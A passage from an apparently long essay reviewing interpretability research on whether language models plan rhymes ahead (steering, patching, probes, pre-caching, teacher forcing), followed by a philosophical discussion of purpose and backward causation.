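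A model that works like this needs to keep track of where the first line ended and look back there before the rhyme is due, but it does not need to choose an ending in advance. Hanna and Ameisen nevertheless count the sound features as forward planning, because these features help cause a later rhyme. When they suppressed a couplet's own sound features and boosted those from another couplet, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a substantial effect given how often they normally rhyme. But a feature for "-ayed" at the end of the first line describes the word already there at least as well as it describes the one to come.

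Steering changed the words in the middle of the line. In the two larger models, the altered line diverged from the original sooner than a randomly sampled second line usually did. But a different line doesn't necessarily prepare better for the new rhyme, so the test for backward planning was more demanding. Suppose the researchers steer the model from the sound of "stayed" toward the sound of "night". They remove the last word from both the original second line and the altered one, keep steering, and let the model finish each. If the altered line prepares for "night", the model should reach that rhyme more often when finishing the altered line than the original.

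Steering produced the new rhyme about equally often from the original and altered lines. The rate was moderate in both cases, so the similarity was not a ceiling effect. Without steering, the altered lines led to the *original* rhyme almost 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the original lines. The second figure is inflated because the researchers chose only couplets that rhymed. The largest models did slightly better than the smaller ones on these tests but did not show clear backward planning.

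Some exceptions occurred over short distances. In a minority of couplets by the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features while models continued children's stories, one continuation changed from a girl who saw a cat "and started to follow it" to a girl who saw a cat "in the night". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the intended word, made sense and adapted the words before it.

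Short-phrase planning probably explains why Maar and colleagues found backward planning in Qwen-3 and Hanna and Ameisen mostly did not. If a model retrieves the rhyme two or three words before the end and writes "in the", a reader who has not seen the first line can guess "night", and the line passes Maar and colleagues' test. Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test, in which the altered line had to help a model that could still look back at the first line. Maar and colleagues also found signs that the rhyme is retrieved late. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads read from the end of the first line throughout the second, but they usually affected the next word only near the end of the second line. In four couplets, copying the output of these heads from a steered run into a normal one reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect.

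### Reading and replacing the line break

Ma and Rui distinguished whether the rhyme information was present from whether the models used it. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, then had each model write its own second line for each first line. They trained probes at the line break to predict the last word of the couplet, using 1,000 of the new couplets for training and the other 200 for testing. The last word came on average eight tokens after the line break. The probes did much better than guessing common words, whereas a probe looking eight tokens ahead in ordinary text did no better.

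The researchers measured how much more accurately a probe could identify the rhyme at the line break than at the first word of the second line. The two accuracies should have been about the same if the model had just carried the rhyme along with everything else. In Gemma 3, the gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. In Qwen-3 and Llama 3, the largest models showed a clear gap, but the smaller ones did not. All three families thus contain a large model with rhyme information concentrated at the line break. Ma and Rui note that attention could still have collected this information there without the model using it.

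To test that, they patched activations between first lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They used five such pairs and sampled each patched second line 20 times. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the activations at the last word changed the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30 of 62. Replacing the activations at the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples. This estimate is rough because there were only five pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%.

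In Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, the last word stayed influential throughout, and the line break had almost no effect in any layer. When Ma and Rui replaced the line break in all layers at once, the rhyme changed in 67% of samples from Gemma 3 27B and in at most 7% from any of the other 13 models.

They also traced how the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma 3 27B. No single attention head had a measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by the strength of their attention from the line break to the last word. Patching the top three together did almost nothing, but patching the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples. To isolate the route more strictly, they replaced only the last word's activations, recorded what the five heads passed on to the line break, and inserted just that into a normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the rate from replacing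 everything at the line break. Random sets of heads had no effect.

These experiments counted only rhymes. The prompts that Ma and Rui list also supply the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Their results are evidence about forward planning, but not about whether the model chooses earlier words to prepare for the rhyme.

### A replication at a different position

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, set out to repeat the Claude experiment in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B with publicly available transcoders. In the main example, the third line of a poem ends in "about" and the prompt stops at "And found a hidden passage", so that the rhyme word comes next. Jacopin suppressed features for words like "out" and injected a feature for "around", repeating this at each token. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.000005% at every position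 but one, where it rose to 46%. A plot of these values has the same single sharp peak as Anthropic's.

The peak was at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word. No words remained before the rhyme for a plan to influence, and any feature that promotes "around" might be expected to work best there. The first version of the paper called this position the planning site. A July 2026 correction withdrew that description and added that the same intervention at the line break had no effect in either model in later tests.

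In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) reported those tests in September and extended them to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Of 444 combinations of a poem and an injected rhyme, 247 had a clear effect, which always peaked at the last token. Randomly chosen features also promoted their own words most strongly there, though much more weakly. The peak therefore shows where an intervention has the most effect, which need not be where the model selects a rhyme. This makes it more striking that interventions affected Claude only at the line break.

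If the prompt already contains the last line up to the rhyme, an intervention at the line break may have too little text left to affect. Jacopin therefore also ended the prompt at the line break and let the models write the whole last line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of that line, and the rhyme did not change. The features evidently represented something like "say this word next". Jacopin selected them by the words they promote, whereas Anthropic's researchers traced theirs back from a finished line, so the test could have missed a plan stored in other features.

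The last experiment avoids this problem because it uses no features. Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a nearly identical poem whose third line had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was changed, and the experiment could have detected an effect of 1.4%. Jacopin calls this result a boundary condition on the Claude result and not a refutation of it, and that seems right. The result also agrees with what Ma and Rui found at the line break in small models.

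The original Gemma paper also claimed that planning is invisible without a transcoder, because six other methods, including mean-difference steering and activation patching, failed to redirect the rhyme. The correction limits this claim to the methods as tested. Jacopin applied mean-difference steering and activation patching at the end of the prompt and counted a success only if one particular word became the most likely. Maar and colleagues steered at the end of the first line and accepted any word with the right sound.

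### Steering, patching and normal use

Steering and patching put different things into a network. Let *a* and *b* be the mean activations for two rhymes, and write the state at the end of a typical first line as *a* + *r*, where *r* is everything else about that line. Steering with a strength of 1.5 gives

*a* + *r* + 1.5(*b* − *a*) = 1.5*b* − 0.5*a* + *r*

The result contains 1.5 times as much of the new rhyme as a natural state would, and a negative amount of the old one. Patching gives roughly *b* + *r*′, so the earlier concern about activating an otherwise idle mechanism applies less to patching.

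Ma and Rui tried both methods on the largest model in each family and got the same pattern. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the line break between layers 30 and 40 produced the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of samples. This is higher than the 63% from patching, perhaps because steering exaggerates the rhyme, though the two tests also used different prompts. Steering had almost no effect in Qwen-3 32B or Llama 3.1 70B, so the small effect of patching in those models is hard to attribute to a weak intervention.

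A successful patch shows that the state at the line break can override the last word when the two conflict, but not that the model normally depends on that state. Better evidence of dependence in Gemma 3 27B is that the last word loses its influence around layer 30, so the later layers must get the rhyme from somewhere else.

Maar and colleagues tested the same model, Gemma 3 27B, by blocking its attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. With both blocked, the model could no longer rhyme well. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and its lines still led up to the rhyme, although they did so best when nothing was blocked. So the model normally uses the line break but can still write rhyming couplets without it.

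The table sets out the evidence from each study. "Last word" and "line break" refer to the end of the first line, or of the third line in Jacopin's poems.

| Study | Models | Is the rhyme information present? | Does injecting another rhyme change the ending? | Does the model normally depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 27B | One feature at the line break in Gemma 2 9B | Yes, at the last word and at the line break | Gemma 3 27B uses both positions and can manage with either |
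| Maar and colleagues | The other models | Not tested systematically | Yes at the last word, little at the line break | Not tested |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 8B and 14B | Yes, at the end of the first line | Yes, in about 40% of couplets | Yes, rhyming fails if the model cannot look back there |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma 3 27B | Yes, at the line break | Yes, at the line break | Yes, on the line break from about layer 30 |
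| Ma and Rui | Qwen-3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B | Yes, at the line break | Only at the last word | On the last word, not the line break |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen-3 0.6B and 1.7B | None found at the line break | Not at the line break | No sign of it at the line break |

### Model size and model family

Larger models are generally better at carrying a rhyme forward from the last word. When Ma and Rui replaced the last word's activations in all layers, the rhyme changed in 1% of samples from the smallest Qwen-3 model, 42% at 4 billion parameters and 76% at 32 billion. Much of this increase is probably because the larger Qwen-3 models are better at rhyming in general. Llama 3 already reached 87% at 3 billion parameters and did no better at 70 billion.

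Use of the line break does not increase with model size in the same way. Gemma 2 9B can be steered there, but patching at the line break has almost no effect in the larger Gemma 3 12B, Qwen-3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where a rhyme is still to come, but not after the second. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not respond to the line break in this way. Some unidentified aspect of the Gemma models' design or training presumably matters. Instruction tuning generally improves rhyming, but it does not explain the response at the line break, which the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also show.

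The relation between backward planning and model size is harder to judge. Hanna and Ameisen saw small improvements up to 14 billion parameters, but they studied only Qwen-3, a family in which nobody has found a working plan at the line break. Gemma 3 27B is the open-weight model most like Claude in this respect. Maar and colleagues found evidence that its lines lead up to the rhyme, but a line can pass their test with just a few well-chosen words at the end. None of these studies steered Gemma 3 27B at the line break and then checked, as Hanna and Ameisen did with Qwen-3, whether the altered line makes the new rhyme easier to reach than the original line does.

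## How training on the next word can produce representations of later words

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B both store an upcoming rhyme at the line break, where the next token is usually an ordinary opening word such as "His". Training scores a language model on the probability it gives to each next token, and information about the rhyme barely helps predict "His". The models probably store the rhyme there because of how training combines the scores from different positions.

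### How a later error changes an earlier computation

During training, a transformer processes a whole passage at once and predicts the next token at each position, using only the tokens up to that point. The loss at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Training reduces the sum of these losses, so it can strengthen a computation at one position because that computation lowers the loss at a later one.

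Take a text of three tokens, "Paris", a comma and "France". The model predicts the comma at "Paris" and predicts "France" at the comma. Suppose that at "Paris" a toy network computes a number *s*, equal to an adjustable weight *w*, and that *s* has no effect on its prediction of the comma. At the comma, attention reads *s* and the network gives "France" the score *z* = 0.5*s*, which it turns into a probability:

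*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

If *w* starts at 0, then *p* is 0.5. To find out how the loss changes with *w*, training multiplies the effects along the path from the error back to the weight:

∂*L*/∂*w* = (∂*L*/∂*z*)(∂*z*/∂*s*)(∂*s*/∂*w*) = (*p* − 1) × 0.5 × 1 = −0.25

The negative sign means that a larger *w* would lower the loss. With a step size of 1, training raises *w* to 0.25, and the next time the network processes this text, it gives "France" a probability of about 53%. The whole correction to the computation at "Paris" came from the error at the comma. It passed backward through the text but affects only later runs.

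In a longer text, each position receives a correction from its own loss and from the loss at every later position that can attend to it. If *θ*(*i*) is the copy of the weights used at position *i*, and *L*(*j*) is the loss at position *j*, the total correction follows

∇*L* = Σ(*i*) Σ(*j* ≥ *i*) ∂*L*(*j*)/∂*θ*(*i*)

The terms with *j* greater than *i* reward preparation for later words. The three-token text has only one such term, the correction at "Paris" from the error in predicting "France".

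### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Useful information about later tokens could also build up without any such reward. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two hypotheses. In the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes something now that helps only later, as the toy network does at "Paris". In the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best serve the present prediction also happen to help with later ones, and later positions use them.

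They used myopic training to separate the two. The model can still read earlier activations, but training treats them as fixed numbers, so no correction passes back to the positions that produced them. In the three-token example, *w* would stay at 0. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

They first built a task that rewards preparation. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number *x* and a switch. When the switch is off, it must output *x*. When the switch is on, it must output a sum over the previous ten numbers:

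*y*(*n*) = sin(10*x*(*n* − 1)) + ... + sin(10*x*(*n* − 10))

A network that prepares for later positions can compute one sine at each position in its first layer and add ten of them in its second. Otherwise, it has to compute all ten from the raw numbers in a single layer. The ordinary networks prepared, since a linear probe could recover sin(10*x*) for the current number *x* from the first layer's output. The probe could hardly have computed the sine itself, because *x* and sin(10*x*) are almost uncorrelated.

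The networks computed the sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. At that rate, a given sine has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being useful. The ordinary network's loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues padded five-digit numbers with zeros to a length of ten. The zeros are easy to predict, so the model can work on the product while processing them. Padding improved the ordinary model, which got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right, but the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5%.

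Models trained on natural language showed much less pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 64-token passages. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which means the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 3.8% and 3.3%, respectively. A model that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model thus kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text, which favors the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

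The gap grew with size across the Pythia models tested, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These runs started from models that had already undergone ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some of the preparation they had learned earlier. The largest Pythia model tested is also only about a tenth the size of Gemma 3 27B. The trend makes pre-caching more plausible in large models, but we can't infer from it how much Gemma or Claude pre-caches.

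Pre-caching also differs from planning. A stored sine helps compute a later answer but does not represent that answer. A planning representation, in turn, may need no pre-caching. When a model chooses between "a" and "an", representing "accountant" helps it predict the very next token, so the loss at that position directly reinforces the representation. "Rabbit" at the line break is a better candidate for pre-caching because it helps so little in predicting the next word, "His".

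The difference suggests two reasons why larger models might form planning representations more reliably. A model that always writes "a" is usually right, so representing the upcoming noun reduces error only in the rarer "an" cases, and a small model may use its limited capacity on more common errors. For rhymes, a larger model may have more capacity to compute things it does not need yet. Both explanations fit the results across model sizes, but neither has been tested directly.

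### The cost of preparing and the effect of shared weights

If preparing for later words takes up room in the activations, a model should do better when it can separate preparation from prediction. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* by inserting an extra token after each real one. Their model makes its predictions at the extra tokens, which later positions can attend to only within a window of 64 tokens. The activations at the real tokens remain available to all later positions and are mainly used there.

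Separation lowered the loss at all five model sizes, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Some of this came from the extra computation, but a control model with the same extra steps and no separation still had a loss about 0.02 higher at every size. Wu and colleagues found a similar drop of 0.02 when they gave a GPT-2 model another model's activations to read, so that it did not have to prepare anything for itself.

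Using the same activations for both jobs therefore seems to make next-word prediction slightly worse, but ordinary training still favors it because later predictions improve more. In the experiments of Monea and colleagues, this loss did not shrink as models grew, although we might expect it to if larger models had spare capacity. The loss is not a measure of planning, because the information that later positions need includes a record of the earlier text.

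*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third possibility, circuit sharing, to pre-caching and breadcrumbs. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so when training adjusts them to compute a feature where it is useful, they may also compute it at positions where it has no immediate use.

Rofin and colleagues studied a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network represents some squares to some extent even though they have no bearing on which moves are legal next. By retracing the training run, the researchers estimated how far each kind of correction had pushed the network toward these representations. For these squares, circuit sharing contributed most, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 9.9 in their units. The interval for pre-caching was 0.6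 to 3.1, and the interval for the immediate prediction included zero.

Myopic training does not remove circuit sharing, so the myopic GPT-2's good performance does not show that all its features helped predict the next token. Pre-caching still matters for computations that need an intermediate result with no immediate use at any position. For example, myopic networks could not learn another task, in which they had to note which tokens came right after an "A" and later produce the most frequent of them.

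A planned rhyme could begin as a by-product of shared weights. Near the end of a line, a model has to find words that rhyme, and the weights that learn to do this are also used at the line break. Candidates such as "rabbit" might therefore appear at the line break even if no training update had rewarded them there, and the model could then learn to use them at later positions. The five attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma 3 27B fit this account as well as they fit pre-caching. Nobody seems to have traced a planned rhyme back through training to see how it began, a history that matters in some theories of purpose.

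### Reading later text from present activations

Several studies have recovered information about later text from a model's current activations. Any of the mechanisms above could have produced this information, so recovering it does not show which one did or whether the model uses it.

In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues studied GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model. From a single hidden state at some layers, they predicted the model's output beyond the next token with more than 48% accuracy. But text is often predictable, so an outside method may be able to guess what follows from a state that simply records the recent words well. They also used interventions to measure how much information a state contains, but did not test whether the model relies on that information when it reaches the later tokens. Hanna and Ameisen note that Pal and colleagues did not call their result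 planning.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did make that claim in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. Their probes used activations from the prompt to predict properties of the whole response, including its length, the number of reasoning steps, the characters in a story and the answer at the end of a multiple-choice response. Some of these properties follow from the prompt. A hard question tends to get a long answer, so a probe for length could succeed by detecting the question's difficulty. A probe can also succeed on activations that have little effect on the response. In the earlier experiment with animal stories, replacing the activations that the probe had read rarely changed the animal.

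Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, wanted to avoid probes that work out the answer for themselves. They trained a network to compress groups of activations into a small set of codes, without telling it what to look for, and then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. From the counts they calculated mutual information:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*))]

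Here *a* is a code for the activations on the prompt and *b* is a code for the state that produces a later token. The value is zero if the two are independent and rises as one becomes more informative about the other.

How far ahead the information reached depended on the task. In text generated from an artificial grammar, mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens, but in a pathfinding task it stayed high. On short paths, the prompt activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, which would make sense if the model worked backward from the goal.

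Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested a model trained on next-token prediction on path-finding problems, each with two correct routes and a decoy. On short paths, the model had 7.6 times as much mutual information with the correct route it did not take as with the decoy. On long paths, the ratio was only 1.45. The model had therefore done more than store the whole map, which also included the decoy. This resembles the competing routes in the Sokoban agent, but in Sokoban the researchers changed the routes and watched the behavior change. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues made no such intervention and say they do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Two sets of activations can share information because both depend on the prompt, even if neither affects the other.

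### Supplying the correct earlier words

Next-token training can also weaken the pressure to plan. In teacher forcing, a model learning to predict the fifth word of a sentence is given the correct first four, even if it would have written different ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that the correct words can reveal so much that the model never learns to work out what should come later in the text.

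They demonstrated this with a path-finding task. Several separate routes leave a central starting point. The model receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the links, and must write out the route that ends at the goal. The easy solution is to begin at the goal, follow the links back to the start and write the result in reverse.

Teacher forcing lets the model take a shortcut. Once the model sees the correct first point after the start, it can find each following point by looking up the one link onward. Only choosing that first point requires looking ahead. Models that learned the shortcut fitted as many as 200,000 training examples perfectly, but on new graphs with *d* routes they chose the right one about 1/*d* of the time, the same as guessing. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first point, the models nearly always followed its route to the end, whether or not it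 led to the goal.

The three-token example helps explain this failure. The correction that reached "Paris" was proportional to *p* − 1, the remaining error on the later token. When the shortcut brings *p* close to 1 for every point after the first, these corrections almost vanish. The model must then learn the whole backward search from the first point alone, and a partly correct search does not reduce the error there. If the search takes five steps and the model could try ten operations at each, only one of 10⁵ combinations might work.

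Two changes to the training support this explanation. Models learned the task when they had to write the route in reverse, because each step was then a simple lookup. Replacing the correct earlier points with blanks also worked on some of the easier graphs, and the models learned the points nearest the goal first. But on most graphs, models trained with blanks could not fit even the training data.

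Later work found the same failure. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a next-token model still did no better than chance at choosing among five routes, while diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing tokens and don't have to generate text from left to right, were almost perfect. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports close to 100% accuracy from a transformer also trained to predict its own next internal state. The difficulty therefore comes from the training objective, not from a limit on what transformers can compute.

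Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem occurs with stories. A writer may invent a backstory to resolve a conflict that appears earlier in the text. A model that is always given the correct conflict and backstory can learn to write the resolution without learning to plan those earlier parts around it.

This path-finding task is an extreme case, however, because the earlier points completely determine the later ones. In the couplet, "His hunger was like a starving" does not determine the last word. Without the need to rhyme, "wolf" would fit at least as well as "rabbit". The model therefore still makes some error at the last word, and training to reduce that error can change what the model computes at the line break. Teacher forcing probably makes planning harder, but not impossible, to learn from ordinary text. The models that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained on next-token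 prediction solved 92% of their short path-finding problems, although a guess is more likely to succeed when there are two correct routes. On long paths, training the model to predict several upcoming tokens at once raised accuracy from 60% to 85%.

### Rewarding the whole output

Reinforcement learning might strengthen planning because the model is rewarded for the result of its own writing, without being shown correct words that could reveal what comes later. In a simple version, training applies the rule given earlier for Sokoban to every token the model wrote, comparing the reward for the whole output with the average reward. If couplets with a good rhyme earn more, every word in a successful couplet becomes more likely, including the early words that made the ending possible. This rewards backward planning more directly than next-token prediction does. But the reward does not single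 out the words that helped, and the method can reinforce only what the model already writes at least sometimes.

*Q♯* (2025) reports a test on the same path-finding task, starting from models that had already learned the shortcut. REINFORCE, which uses a rule like the one above, left accuracy at 1/*d* or lower. DPO, another common method, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, reduced accuracy to zero. The paper suggests that the shortcut is hard to unlearn. The paper's own method, also called Q♯, learns to estimate future reward and reached almost perfect accuracy. Rewarding whole outputs is evidently not enough in this task. However, the experiment measured only accuracy, and its starting point was unusually unfavorable.

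No published experiment seems to have compared a language model's planning representations before and after reinforcement learning, so the evidence is indirect. The Sokoban agent learned to plan from rewards alone, so reinforcement learning can produce planning representations in at least one kind of network. Reinforcement learning does not seem necessary for steering at the line break to work, since it also works in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

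For a direct test, experimenters could reward the base version of Gemma 3 27B for the quality of whole couplets. Before and after this training, they would replace the rhyme at the line break and apply the test for backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen used on couplets by Qwen-3.

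## Whether the future outcome causes anything

During training, an error on a later word changes how a network computes at an earlier position, but only in later runs. Within a single run of a finished model, the later word cannot change the earlier computation. For a transformer that writes from left to right, this follows from its architecture.

### What an activation can depend on

Number the tokens of a text *x*(1), *x*(2) and so on. Before the first layer, the activations at position *i* depend only on the token there and on its place in the text. Each layer then computes from the layer below, and attention reaches no further than position *i*:

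*h*(*l*, *i*) = *G*(*h*(*l* − 1, 1), ..., *h*(*l* − 1, *i*))

Here *G* is the calculation that layer *l* performs. If the activations below depend only on tokens up to their own positions, then *h*(*l*, *i*) depends only on tokens 1 to *i*. This holds before the first layer, so it holds after the first layer, then after the second, and so on to the last. The last layer at position *i* gives the probabilities for the next token, so the choice of that token depends only on tokens 1 to *i* and a random number *u*:

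*x*(*i* + 1) = *S*(*x*(1), ..., *x*(*i*), *u*(*i* + 1))

The prompt and the random numbers drawn so far therefore determine the text so far and all the activations that produced it. Neither equation includes later events.

Suppose Claude has written "His hunger was like a starving", and an experimenter saves the state of the program. Starting from that state each time, the experimenter first lets the model write "rabbit", then stops the program instead, and then types "piano" in place of the model's word. The six earlier words and the activations at the line break are the same in all three cases, although "rabbit" occurs in only one. Whatever made the model write "like" had already happened before the cases diverged.

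The philosopher Max Black used a test of this kind in 1956 to argue that an effect cannot precede its cause. Anyone who suspects that a later event causes an earlier one can wait until the earlier one has happened and then try to prevent the later one. A defender of backward causation could reply that, where it operates, something always foils the attempt. That reply is hard to sustain for a program, because the experimenter can run it from the same saved state both with and without the later event.

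The ending may still be good *evidence* about the earlier words. Lines that end in "rabbit" probably contain "like a" more often than other lines do, so someone who saw only the last word could better guess the middle. This correlation arises because the state at the line break makes both "like a" and "rabbit" more likely, and "like a starving" then makes "rabbit" more likely still.

Beam search generates text by keeping several unfinished drafts and dropping those with a low total probability. An improbable word late in a draft can cause the program to discard the whole draft, so the later word affects which earlier words the reader sees. It does this only by affecting the choice between drafts, which the program makes after generating the earlier words in the usual way, so beam search is not an exception.

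The argument about position applies only to models that write from left to right. Information in Leela passes between squares in every direction, and a diffusion language model can revise the start of a sentence to fit its end. But squares and positions in a text are not moments in time. Leela's input is the current board, which does not contain the later move, and a diffusion model bases each revision only on the results of earlier ones. The Sokoban agent's recurrent update uses the previous memory and the current board. None of these calculations takes a future state as an input.

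### The missing goal-object

Philosophers first discussed this problem about much simpler machines. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed an account of purpose that covers both animals and machines, and became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

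Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation to another object or event. They call purposeful behaviour "teleological" only when it is under negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. A torpedo that steers toward its target is their example of an intrinsically purposeful machine. A clock is not purposeful in their sense, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because it moves toward no particular final condition.

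They also reject causes that come after their effects. In their view, teleology fell into disrepute mainly because people had defined it to include such causes, and scientists then rejected the useful idea of purpose as well. The older meaning of the word did not obviously require such causes. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) traces the word to Christian Wolff, who coined it in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things.

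The difficulty is their claim that purposeful behaviour needs "signals from the goal" at some point. This causes no problem for a torpedo, because the signals come from the ship, which exists now, and not from the collision, which may never happen. The word "goal" covers both the ship and the collision, but the account works only because there is a ship. The couplet has nothing like the ship while the model is writing the line. Rosenblueth and colleagues do allow for actions without feedback along the way, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too quick for the snake to correct, but the frog is also there before the strike begins.

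A search can have a goal even when the thing sought does not exist, and in that case the thing cannot guide the search. Israel Scheffler raised this problem of the missing goal-object against the cybernetic account in 1959. Tugby finds an earlier version in work by Richard Taylor from 1950, and gives the example of scientists who search for a chemical element that does not exist. A poet who needs a perfect rhyme for "month" may be in the same position.

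Scheffler also raised what he called the difficulty of multiple goals. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, illustrates it with Scheffler's example of a cat crouching at a mousehole. If no mouse appears, the crouching fits the cat being after a mouse, but it also fits the cat being after a bird. An unfinished couplet is just as ambiguous. If someone stops Claude after "His hunger was", the line could end with "rabbit", "habit" or many other words.

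One response is that the cat's goal is a mouse because the cat would have pounced if a mouse had appeared. Tugby describes two objections, using another of Scheffler's examples, a dog that paws at the door of a cave. First, the dog may want to get out and yet stay inside once the door opens and it feels the cold. The definition could exclude cases in which the dog changes its goal, but then it would be circular. Second, something about the dog must make it true that it would leave if the door opened, and the obvious candidate is its goal.

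Both objections are easier to answer for a network. An experimenter can restart the same saved state under many conditions and test what the model would have written. Experiments have also found part of what makes those facts true, since the model writes a different line when experimenters suppress the "rabbit" features at the line break. An explanation that appeals to what would have happened therefore depends on an internal state that is already present.

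Fred Adams gave a reply of this kind in 1979. According to Tugby, Adams held that feedback comes from a representation of the target, not the target itself. In a thermostat, the dial position represents the target temperature even if the room never gets that warm. This removes the need for a goal-object, but the representation does not always pick out a single goal. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at Claude's line break, so if the model had stopped there, its activations would have narrowed the possible goals to a few candidates, but not necessarily to one.

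### Belief and desire as present causes

The general form of this reply is older than cybernetics. In *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1925), Ducasse asked how a fact that has not yet occurred could cause one that has. He began by distinguishing two kinds of law. If a law has the form "if *X*, then *Y*", *X* can explain *Y*. If it has the form "only if *X*, then *Y*", *X* is necessary for *Y*, as moisture is necessary for a plant to live. But the plant's later survival does not explain why the soil is moist now.

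People tend to fill the gap by positing an intelligence that knows *Y* depends on *X* and brings about *X* for that reason. Ducasse accepts such explanations where there is independent evidence of the intelligence, but points out that they rest on a different law: if an agent believes that *Y* depends on *X*, and desires *Y*, then the agent is likely to do *X*. This law requires the agent to believe that *Y* depends on *X*, but the belief need not be true.

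The line can end with "rabbit" only if some phrase leads up to that word, but this doesn't explain why the model wrote "like". An explanation has to mention something that was already present when the model wrote "like" and that favoured it. The model's state at the line break is a candidate.

Ducasse holds that an act is purposive only if the agent believes in a law connecting the act with the result, desires the result, and acts because of both. He adds that it makes no essential difference whether we describe the belief and desire in terms of consciousness or nerve currents, so mechanism and purpose are compatible. A prospector digging for gold meets the conditions, but a squirrel storing nuts does not if we deny that it believes the nuts will save it from starving next winter.

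Ducasse's definition excludes some machines that the cybernetic account admits. His example is a water tank with a ball float that falls when the level drops and opens the intake, which restores the level. He calls this purely mechanical, and says people call the restored level an "end" only because they take an interest in it. But the remaining error in the water level controls the valve, which is what Rosenblueth and colleagues mean by teleological behaviour.

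Claude's couplet is an intermediate case between the prospector and the tank. Unlike the tank, the model has an internal state that stands for an absent result. The experiments show one kind of state with effects on several words, but they do not show a belief about what leads to "rabbit" and a separate desire for "rabbit". Ducasse's answer to the problem of timing does not depend on resolving this, because any belief or desire the model has would be a present state.

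### Rosen's anticipatory systems

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen treated anticipation more formally in *Anticipatory Systems* (1985). He defines an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and changes its present state according to the model's predictions for a later time. An example is a walker who sees a bear on the path ahead and turns back. The walker turns because of a prediction that they will encounter the bear, and the encounter itself never happens.

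Let *s*(*t*) be the state of the system and *m*(*t*) the present state of its internal model. The model runs faster than the events it models, so *m*(*t*) is an estimate of how things will be at the later time *t* + *τ*. We can then compare two rules:

*s*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*s*(*t*), *s*(*t* + *τ*))

*s*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*s*(*t*), *m*(*t*))

The first rule uses a future state, and the second uses only present ones. If the model is accurate, both rules produce the same behaviour, which is why an anticipatory system can look as though the future controls it. If the model's prediction is wrong, a system following the second rule acts on the mistaken prediction, whereas one following the first would respond to what actually happens later.

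Rosen's definition describes the second rule, and the evidence from networks fits that rule too. When Lindsey and colleagues planted "green" at the line break, Claude wrote toward "green", regardless of what it would otherwise have written.

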